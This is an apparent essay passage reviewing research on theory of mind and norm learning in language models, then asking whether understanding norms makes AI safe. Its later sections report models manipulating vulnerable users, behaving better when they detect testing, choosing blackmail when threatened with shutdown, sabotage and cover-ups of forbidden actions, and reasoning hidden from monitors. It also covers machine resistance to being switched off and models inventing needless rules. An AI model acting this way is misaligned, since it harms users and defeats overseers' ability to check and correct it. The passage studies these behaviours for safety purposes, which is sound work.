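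People interpret one another under pressures such as the need for trust and the risk of exclusion. In their edited workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) question whether a machine can have the benefits of theory of mind without anything like those pressures. High scores in games don't settle this question, because the points give the model a reason to pay attention to its partner.

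Better tests could show whether a model is inferring what people know or repeating learned answers. If it is inferring, its answer should change when a small detail changes what people can see, as with the transparent bag, and stay the same when only the wording or setting changes. The psychologist Geoff Bird, a speaker at the workshop, considers this generalisation across contexts the core of theory of mind and called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. Developers could also remove false-belief stories from a model's training text and check whether it still has the ability. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models because their training data is secret.

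The most informative experiment on how models act would change what a model represents about its partner while the two are working together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes trying this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on what each player knows. The paper gives three possible reasons why a model might answer correctly and then act badly. The model may lack the ability, it may have it but not use it unless asked, or its representation of the partner's belief may have no connection to its choice of action. Llama 3 played poorly even when the opponent's next move was available to it, which favours the last explanation for that model.

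Sahin and colleagues have changed a model's answers by altering such representations. The equivalent test for the care robot would be to alter its internal record to show that the night nurse already knows about the new dose. If the robot had been on its way to tell her and now went to its charging station instead, it would be using its representation of her knowledge to decide what to do.

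## Tests of whether models know norms and can learn new ones

A robot that keeps perfect track of what the night nurse knows may still offer a visitor the wrong armchair if it doesn't know what the home permits. Researchers test knowledge of norms separately. Some studies ask models about norms that most adults in a country already know, such as not singing at a job interview. Others invent a norm and test whether a model learns it from a group that enforces it. Models do extremely well with familiar norms and much less well with invented ones.

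### Estimating what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. A group of 555 people in the United States had rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), with about 40 ratings for each. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating, then measured how far the model's estimates and each participant's ratings were from the actual averages.

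GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants' estimates. The participants could only give whole numbers, but the model still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. With rounded estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because participants gave their own ratings while the models estimated the average. Suppose half the participants rate a kiss at the cinema 3 and half rate it 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error. Every participant is off by 2 points despite reporting their own view accurately. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared standard rather than a personal taste.

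A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), gave people the same task as the models. The researchers asked 320 people and six language models to estimate the average ratings, and the models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked what others would say on average.

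Models may be good at this because so many people wrote their training text. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites a description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". If that is right, we should expect a model to know an average. The results support Leibo and colleagues' claim that a system trained to predict human behaviour already knows a great deal about what is appropriate. They are also evidence against the idea that a machine has to learn a familiar norm the way a child does, by sharing attention with people who follow it.

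### Errors that the models share

The four models that Strimling and colleagues tested tended to misjudge the same scenarios. Participants rated mumbling at the movies 4.0 on average, but the models' estimates ranged from about 1 to 2. Participants may have been lenient because a mumble disturbs others less than talking does. All four models overrated kissing at the movies. Three of them underrated reading in church, and the researchers suspect that these models missed the obvious interpretation that people in church read hymns and prayers.

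Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of this similarity comes from chance errors in the human averages, because the researchers compared every model with the same averages. But those averages were fairly precise, so most of the similarity probably comes from the models themselves.

The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates improved accuracy only a little, because the models shared errors. Averaging people's estimates helped greatly, since one person's mistakes tended to cancel another's. Combining estimates from people and models was the most accurate. A care home that wanted to check its robot's judgement would therefore learn more from its staff than from a second robot, even though most of the staff would do worse than the robot on their own.

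### Norms in ninety societies

Norms vary between societies, so knowing the average American view is of limited use in Algiers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society.

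The models made societies look too similar. For a given scenario, the standard deviation of their estimates across societies was only 43–49% as large as that of the 90 survey averages. The models were also poor at telling which societies accept a behaviour more than others. Across societies, the correlation between their estimates and the survey for a single scenario averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Asking in the local language instead of English helped only modestly.

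The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. If so, a model trained on text misses the differences that nobody thinks worth mentioning. The armchair rule is an extreme case of a norm that nobody writes about.

The researchers also tested the models without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. A robot using such a model would probably start from the model's idea of American manners if nobody told it where it was.

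The survey did not use representative samples, and on average 70% of the respondents in each society were students. The sampling is unlikely to explain much of the models' error, because GPT-5 did little better when the researchers asked it about students and compared its answers with students' ratings. It is less clear whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

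Even an accurate rating of a behaviour leaves out how people will respond to it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising a norm from anticipating who will enforce it and how. A newcomer learning a norm from sanctions has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the rule from people's responses.

### A café with a hidden rule

NormGym, the test that Li and colleagues built, requires this. The newcomer enters a simulated café on a grid and has to reach a place such as a chair or the counter, then leave. The other customers follow one of 50 arbitrary norms from four families. Access norms restrict where anyone may go, for example by forbidding the left-hand door. Procedure norms restrict how customers move, for example by forbidding a step on two turns in a row. Coordination norms set the shape of the queue, such as a bend to the left. Allocation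 norms divide up seats, doors or space, for example by reserving one corner for customers in orange shirts.

The newcomer earns 10 points for reaching each of its two goals and loses 20 for every sanction, so a newcomer that knew the norm would never gain by breaking it. After 200 steps of learning, the model carries its written hypothesis about the norm into three new episodes in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without violating the norm.

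| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in another building | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller models with public weights succeeded in at most 3.3% of café episodes. The large models reached most of the goals, so the task itself was fairly easy for them. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but no other model, after telling it the norm. Its success rate more than doubled, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm rather than from being unable to follow it.

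The human score of 88% counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people attempted two norms each, covering 25 of the 50 norms, so there were about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues kept only the best one because they wanted to confirm that people could solve the test. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of four would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This equals 88% when p is about 41%, which is lower than Claude Opus 5's score. People and norms differ, so 41% is not an estimate of how the average person did, but we can't tell from the published figure whether the average person does better than the best model.

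Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement learning agents from scratch, for a million steps per norm. Like the newcomer described by R_task − λω, these agents earned points for the task and lost points for sanctions. When sanctions and collisions carried no penalty, the agents reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. When both were penalized, the agents stood still more than half the time and succeeded in only 8.0% or 12.7% of episodes, depending on the type of network. A care robot that learned this way might avoid breaking household rules by never leaving its charging station.

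### Learning from one's own mistakes

During the 200 steps, each language model wrote down its hypotheses about the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how close each model's hypotheses, including its own, were to the actual norm. The stronger models' hypotheses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Their hypotheses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they watched others comply.

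In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that customers must not move when they were within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other customers make 173 such moves without a sanction, but kept the rule until it was next penalized itself. If people sanction nine violations in ten, as in the earlier example of the lounge with two doors, two of those unsanctioned moves should have made the rule about 90 times less likely relative to there being no rule.

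This may reflect the records the models received rather than a failure of social learning. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on watching others and their own mistakes equally. But the models had easier access to their own past sanctions than to other customers'. Each model received a written record of its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it had been sanctioned. When another customer broke the norm, a red X appeared in the picture for one step but was not included in the written record. A person with a diary that recorded only their own mistakes might also learn mostly from those. The experiment would be more convincing if the record included everyone's sanctions in the same way.

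The models also invented rules. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more, and 43% of the rules it stated had no basis in the real norm. In one case it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a particular route to the exit and several areas to avoid. Most of the norms that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner accepted were also false. NormGym doesn't penalise an imaginary rule unless it stops the newcomer from reaching its goals, so a cautious model can score well with many of them. In a care home, imaginary rules would make a robot less useful, for example if it refused to enter the kitchen because it had never seen a visitor go in.

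### Training a model to learn norms

Because the models did so poorly with other people's sanctions, Li and colleagues tried to train the skill. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that had never succeeded in the café, and split the norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing. Some versions practised picking the hidden norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, or judging whether another customer's move broke the norm. Another version practised both choosing actions and judging moves.

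The version with both kinds of practice did best, raising the success rate on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes, with three episodes for each of 17 norms). The version that practised only judging others improved at judging from 53.4% to 79.9% on norms it had not trained on, but it never succeeded in the café. The same gap between answering questions about other people and acting on the answers appeared in the tests of theory of mind. The judging-only version also started at a disadvantage, because the researchers had first trained the others on examples of successful play.

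None of this training made the model revise its hypothesis much after seeing others sanctioned. A larger model, or one trained on whole episodes instead of single decisions, might respond better.

### A debate that excludes outsiders

In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, joins two better-informed models and tries to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows their hidden norm. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The experiments use 48 norms, such as putting a star in every message, staying under 30 words, and writing the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore". Over 50 questions, the newcomer goes from mostly watching the other two to mostly taking part.

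A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates almost never learned the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, well short of what it could reach when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a normative module, in four versions, that edits each message before the newcomer sends it.

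- Direct Edit receives transcripts of past debates and rewrites the message to match how the others communicate. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it ignored.
- The theory of mind module writes down what the newcomer currently takes the norm to be and what each of the other two seems to believe it is, then combines these into one hypothesis.

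Adding a module helped substantially, which is why Wynn and colleagues think that models need one. However, the newcomer with only a memory had no instructions about a hidden norm. It was told to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. Three of the modules had instructions to look for a norm, and Direct Edit had instructions to match the others' style. New staff at a care home know without being told that the place has customs, but the experiment had no condition in which a newcomer with only a memory knew that there was a rule to find. Adding a sentence to say so might have produced some of the improvement seen with the modules.

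Success also depended heavily on the kind of norm. The newcomer's messages followed the norm about 61% of the time when it only required inserting something, such as a symbol, but only 17% of the time when it required using a word an exact number of times. Some differences had nothing to do with how hard the rule was. With one underlying model, Direct Edit began messages with the required word 62% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax". A learner that had grasped the idea of an opening word should do about equally well with both.

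### Copying everything

Wynn and colleagues then gave the background agents personal quirks that the group did not require, such as writing only in lower case. Modules that were better at following the real norm also copied the quirks more, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The theory of mind module identified this norm, but its rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

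Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside, since it gets the newcomer into the debate whichever feature matters. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and chose quirks that used up space, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Children become more selective when copying useless actions puts them at a disadvantage. With the modules, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply, by more than half with the strongest underlying model, Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues infer from this that the modules kept copying. That is probably right, but these scores don't distinguish a message that ran out of room for the symbol from one written by a module that never learned the symbol mattered.

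Li and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other customers an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect record on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In NormGym, the newcomer sees other customers being sanctioned, so it can check which behaviour leads to a red X, whereas in the debates the background agents always comply and only the newcomer is met with silence. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than the models used in the modules, and the researchers tested it only on norms it had already mastered.

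The two tests also scored copying differently. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied quirk, whereas a newcomer in NormGym could pause after every step and still score 100%, as long as it reached its goals and kept the real norm. Even under these favourable conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on two norms that forbade a particular door. In one of them, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the other customers' pauses. This mistake and the imaginary rules in NormGym's main experiment suggest that stronger models also confuse what people happen to do with what a group requires, though less often or less harmfully.

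### What the theory of mind module adds

The central claim of the developmental view is that a newcomer learns norms by understanding other minds. The module that estimates what others believe comes closest to testing this claim, but its results give the claim little support. Direct Edit, which represents neither beliefs nor rules, was the strongest module overall and followed the norm in about 61% of messages.

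The theory of mind module did better than Infer + Edit in a smaller comparison on six norms, with Qwen3 8B as the underlying model. It followed the norm 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Infer + Edit. The standard error across the six norms was nearly 15 percentage points, so the module's average could depend on one or two of them. The module also had advantages unrelated to reasoning about other minds. It called the underlying model five times after each debate, whereas Infer + Edit called it once. Its prompt included instructions to compare the group's messages with the newcomer's and to pay special attention to small symbols at the beginning or end. Infer + Edit received only examples of correct use, with no such hint.

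Wynn and colleagues varied one part of the module's social reasoning. They added estimates of what each background agent thought about the newcomer, such as whether the newcomer seemed to know the norm, and this raised the success rate by only 1.1 percentage points. They did not test the module without its estimates of what the other agents believed about the norm, which would be the most important comparison.

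The module may also have had little chance to help. Its designers asked it to work out each background agent's belief, but pooled the agents' messages without saying who had written which. More importantly, both background agents knew the norm and always followed it, so once a newcomer had worked out the norm, estimating each agent's belief separately added nothing. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much theory of mind would help in a group where people disagree, make mistakes or miss what others do.

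### A social weakness or a general one

Models might fail these tests because they are bad at learning from other people, or because they are bad at discovering hidden rules of any kind. Some of the failures clearly come from general weaknesses. To use a word exactly twice, a model has to keep count through a whole message, whoever made the rule. The models in NormGym also settled too early on incomplete hypotheses, which could happen just as easily when solving a puzzle.

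ARC-AGI-3 is a useful comparison because it tests whether an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, without a community or sanctions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he quoted ARC Prize results showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

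So the best models became much better at discovering hidden rules within eight months. If a general weakness caused most of the failures in NormGym, these newer models should do far better there than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If they still ignored what happened to other customers, the weakness would look more social. But nobody has reported results for them. Neither NormGym nor the debate experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the estimates for 90 societies also came from older models. So 55.3% may not be the limit of what current models can do.

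Progress on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over completely, because agents there learn from the effects of their own actions, and the models in NormGym were already best at learning from their own mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also show how much the set-up can matter, so a memory that recorded everyone's sanctions might raise NormGym scores without changing the models.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same café without people. Coloured blocks would slide across the grid along the customers' paths, and a light would flash wherever a customer would have been sanctioned, so the newcomer would have the same evidence about the rule. If a model learned the rule from the blocks but not from the customers, it would have trouble with social evidence in particular. If it did equally badly with both, either its weakness would be general or the problem would lie in how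 the set-up presents events that happen to something other than the model.

### Isolating the inference of mental states

A café full of blocks would still not show whether theory of mind helps a newcomer learn norms. Testing this requires a situation where a learner that considers beliefs and one that ignores them reach different conclusions from the same events. Neither NormGym nor the debates provides one, because in both, violations always draw a sanction and nobody is mistaken about what somebody else did.

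We can construct such a situation with the lounge's two doors. Suppose a newcomer knows that the home forbids exactly one of them, red or blue, and considers each equally likely to be the forbidden one. A visitor comes in through the blue door while a nurse has her back turned. The nurse has just heard the red door bang in the wind, so she thinks he used it and frowns at him. As before, people sanction what they take to be a violation with probability 0.9 and anything else with probability 0.05.

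| How the newcomer interprets the frown | Chance of a frown if red is forbidden | Chance of a frown if blue is forbidden | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a response to what the visitor did | 0.05 | 0.90 | Blue is forbidden (95%) |
| As a response to what the nurse believes he did | 0.90 | 0.05 | Red is forbidden (95%) |

A newcomer that ignores the nurse's belief becomes confident of the wrong rule, and similar events would make it more confident. Researchers could mix such cases with ordinary ones, in which the nurse sees everything, and check whether the newcomer's hypothesis changes only when her belief does. They should use invented rules and unfamiliar scenes so that a model can't rely on a standard story about someone who turns her back.

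The experiment would also need a version without a mind to reason about. A buzzer could replace the nurse, with its wires crossed so that it registers the blue door as the red one. The newcomer would do the same calculation but keep track of a faulty sensor instead of a false belief. Sahin and colleagues made a similar comparison when they replaced beliefs with photographs and Python code. A model that handled both versions would have what it needs to learn from mistaken people, whether or not it has any mechanism specific to minds. If it handled only the buzzer, its difficulty would be with mental states in particular.

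The lounge would be a fairer test of Wynn and colleagues' theory of mind module. The module should be compared with a copy that gets the same hints and makes the same number of calls to the underlying model, but doesn't estimate what anyone believes. In the original debates, this copy might have done just as well, because both background agents were right about the norm and about whether the newcomer had followed it, but in the lounge it would tell visitors to use the red door.

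## Whether understanding norms makes a system safe

A robot that keeps track of what the nurse has seen can learn the right rule even when she frowns by mistake. It also knows when her back is turned, so it knows when it could use the red door without anyone frowning. Whether it does so depends on its motivation, meaning whatever leads it to choose one action over another. None of the tests of social understanding or norm learning measures motivation directly.

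Motivation matters most when nobody could stop the system from misbehaving. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) looks for ways to control an advanced system's motivations well enough that it behaves even when misbehaving would succeed. A care robot that follows the rules only when staff are in the room would fail that standard, however well it understood the rules.

### What theory of mind adds to a system's motives

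A system can harm people just by misunderstanding them. If a resident says "leave me alone" after a difficult phone call, she probably wants half an hour of quiet but still wants to be called for dinner. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) expects a system with a better theory of mind to be more capable of acting on people's goals, cooperating with them, and helping them settle conflicts with each other. Ward also argues that a system can't care about our preferences for their own sake unless it has preferences about preferences, which requires some theory of mind.

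Ward's evidence is that GPT-4 had a better theory of mind than earlier models and that people also rated its behaviour as better aligned. GPT-4 differed from those models in many other ways, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether one improvement caused the other.

Ward calls theory of mind "dual-use" because manipulation and deception need it too. Spite also needs it, since wanting someone to be miserable requires some idea of what would make them so. To deceive somebody on purpose, a system has to plan for that person to believe something false. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes experiments in which GPT-4 could carry out such a plan, while an older version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. Larger models also deceived smaller ones in a game where players must hide their role. But the rules of that game require deception, so these results show an ability to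 deceive rather than a tendency to do so.

Other experiments come closer to measuring a tendency. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes how models trained on users' feedback learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. The reward encouraged manipulation, and the models' understanding of users helped them choose whom to manipulate. In other experiments, models behaved more safely when they recognised that they were being tested, and the effect was stronger in larger models. A care home that judged its robot by how it behaved during an inspection could therefore be badly misled.

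Better understanding can make a robot's conduct worse if its motives stay the same. Suppose a robot gains 3 from a forbidden short cut but loses 5 if somebody is watching, which happens 80% of the time. A robot that can't tell when people are watching expects to lose 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it never takes the short cut. A robot that can tell takes it whenever nobody is watching, or one time in five. If the robot also cared about the residents and counted the harm to them as a loss of more than 3, it would avoid the short cut whether or not anyone was watching. Its understanding would then only help it notice what else might upset them.

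Developers can hardly keep theory of mind out of AI systems, since models learn some of it from text, and people would lose its benefits if they did. It can also protect against deception, which is how *AVCORP* (2026) uses it. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose measuring it as part of safety testing. They found that successive open-weight models had improved at reading comprehension without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. A high theory-of-mind score would be a reason to examine a model's motives more carefully, though it would not mean that the model was dangerous.

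### What psychopathy does and does not show

Psychopathy, a lasting pattern of shallow emotion, manipulation and lack of remorse, is the best-known human case of understanding without concern. In 1996 the psychologist James Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic offenders a demanding test of theory of mind, with stories about bluffs, white lies and sarcasm. The psychopathic offenders did about as well as other offenders.

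Psychopaths' knowledge of norms also seems better than Nichols's account suggests. He relied on findings that psychopaths fail to treat harmful acts as distinctively moral. In those studies, an offender who wanted to make a good impression could call every violation serious. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues prevented this in a 2012 study by telling prisoners how many acts on a list most people would consider wrong even if no rule forbade them, then having them choose which ones. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they chose.

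Psychopaths may still differ from other people in when they use their understanding. Lindsay Drayton and colleagues reported in 2018 that psychopathic offenders could take another person's perspective when asked, but were less likely than others to do so automatically. A robot could have the same weakness if it considered a resident's feelings only when its task required it.

This research shows that a mind can understand other people and know their norms without being moved by either. So high scores on tests of understanding can't establish that a machine is safe. An article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, goes further, arguing that AI agents are sociopathic by nature because they feel nothing for others and, unlike human sociopaths, don't fear the consequences for themselves.

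That goes too far, because a lack of feeling may explain why nothing restrains a harmful impulse, but not where the impulse comes from. Human psychopaths want money, status and excitement as other people do. A thermostat also feels nothing, but it has no such desires. A machine's goals depend on its training, which can make it considerate or ruthless whether or not it feels anything.

It would be equally risky to assume that a model with a kind manner has a kind person's motives. The LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that a model's character is unlikely to resemble that of a person with the same traits, because language models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is very unlike the way people learn. When a human carer is patient with a confused resident every day for a year, we can reasonably infer that she won't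 steal from him because we know how such traits go together in people, but we don't yet know which traits go together in models.

### Giving machines a concern for others

If understanding can exist without concern, designers may have to build in the concern separately. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue in *Science Robotics* (2023) that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and displaying emotions and has neglected feeling. They think this promotes sociopathic behaviour, and want machines that are artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had earlier proposed robots that sense their own vulnerability. A robot that could be damaged, and registered damage as bad, would have some basis for treating damage to others as bad.

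Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a related view from a theory of the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies inborn drives. He thinks these include the social instincts behind compassion and the wish for approval. An AI that copied only the learning part could become very good at understanding people without caring about them. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the social instincts operate, so that designers can write similar ones into an AI's reward and leave out envy and the urge to dominate.

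Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a very simple version of such a motive. Their experiment is based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. An agent in a grid world earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. Some squares contain vats, and the agent can smash any vat next to it. The game gives it no reward for saving a trapped person or sparing a vat.

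The researchers added two terms to the agent's reward. One penalised irreversible damage, and the other, the empathy term, rewarded the agent for improving the other person's situation. The agent judged that person's situation as if it were in their place, which it could do because it had been stuck in vats itself. The table compares agents trained with and without each term.

| What the agent's reward included | Rescues when the person was on the shortest route | Rescues when the person was off the route | Vats left standing when nobody was trapped on the route |
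|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 98.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| The task and the damage penalty | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
| The task and empathy | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The agent trained only on the task appeared to rescue the trapped person when they were in its way, because it smashed the vat to get past. When the person was off to one side, it left them trapped. Tests of a machine's motives therefore need cases in which the helpful action doesn't serve the machine's own task. The agent with only the damage penalty also left the person in the vat, because it had learned to break nothing.

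Tong and colleagues' agents rescued people because the designers had put empathy into the reward. Tong and colleagues nevertheless describe the agents as spontaneously altruistic and say that human altruism originates in theory of mind. The experiment shows that concern for others changes what an agent does. It doesn't show whether theory of mind would produce that concern, and psychopathy suggests that it needn't. Byrnes could accept this, since he also thinks that social drives have to come from something other than learning.

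Imagining oneself in someone else's place also works only if both like and dislike the same things. The method succeeds in the grid world because being stuck is bad for both the agent and the trapped person. But a care robot that found it bad to stand idle might keep waking residents from their afternoon naps. It would need to learn what each resident likes, which again requires understanding. Empathy can also be unfair, since a robot moved by visible distress would spend its day with the resident who complains most and neglect one who eats alone without complaining.

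Artificial vulnerability also gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, because the machine registers damage to itself as bad. Such a machine might be able to suffer, in which case its makers would have moral obligations to it. Ward thinks that if some AI systems turn out to be persons, the aim of controlling them may be ethically untenable. These problems apply less to a machine rewarded for other people's welfare but not its own.

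### Training on cases and training with reasons

Developers of language models mostly try to shape motivation through training examples and documents, without simulating feelings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the clearest comparison of methods. The researchers started from tests in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

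The models that chose blackmail could already recognize it as a norm violation. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", then argued that its assigned goal mattered more.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model did not misbehave, but this had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new example answers by instructing the model to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The model also behaved well in these examples, but it more often explained why. In another set of examples, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer.

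| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most impressive, because they looked least like the tests and needed about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of cases. But their benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of writing them, a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude more closely. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

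It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. The instruction used to produce the better examples also told the model to be transparent, respect society's rules and let people make the final decisions, so the examples probably expressed more commitment to norms as well as more explanation. A cleaner experiment would compare answers with equally firm commitments, half with reasons and half without. The reasons the model stated to users may also differ from whatever determines its choice.

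Training on cases close to the test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A robot trained never to open one resident's letters might still listen at another's door, and the home would have lost a test that could have revealed the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training survived later reinforcement learning. Yet the models did not fully adopt the character they had read about. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Opus 4.5 still did. In one test, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario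 gave the AI a name other than Claude, so it could evidently describe a set of values without holding them consistently.

OpenAI had much less success with documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had found that small models behave better or worse depending on how the AIs in their training text behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tried the same idea in a model about the size of its o4-mini, using 230,000 documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The two versions differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions that resembled the scenarios in the documents, but showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and tasks. On one benchmark, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

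The two projects used different documents, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents may do more by changing what a model learns from later training than by changing its conduct directly. Two models given the same training on examples could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

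Other work at OpenAI gives more reason to think that training a model to behave well in some situations improves its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare in realistic conversations. It did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without these conversations. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in unrelated areas. The model was harder to corrupt afterwards with harmful instructions or further training.

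Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Evans favours the explanation that such training changes the model's idea of which character it is playing. This would also explain why examples that convey a whole character seem to work better than isolated refusals.

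In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the May findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods generalise where the obvious one fails, but warned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful conduct elsewhere. It does mean that a near-zero rate on the blackmail tests is weak evidence about untested situations.

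Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to check its motives. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers are therefore trying to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. People disagree about how worrying the present situation is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and worries mainly about future ones.

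### When a single violation is too many

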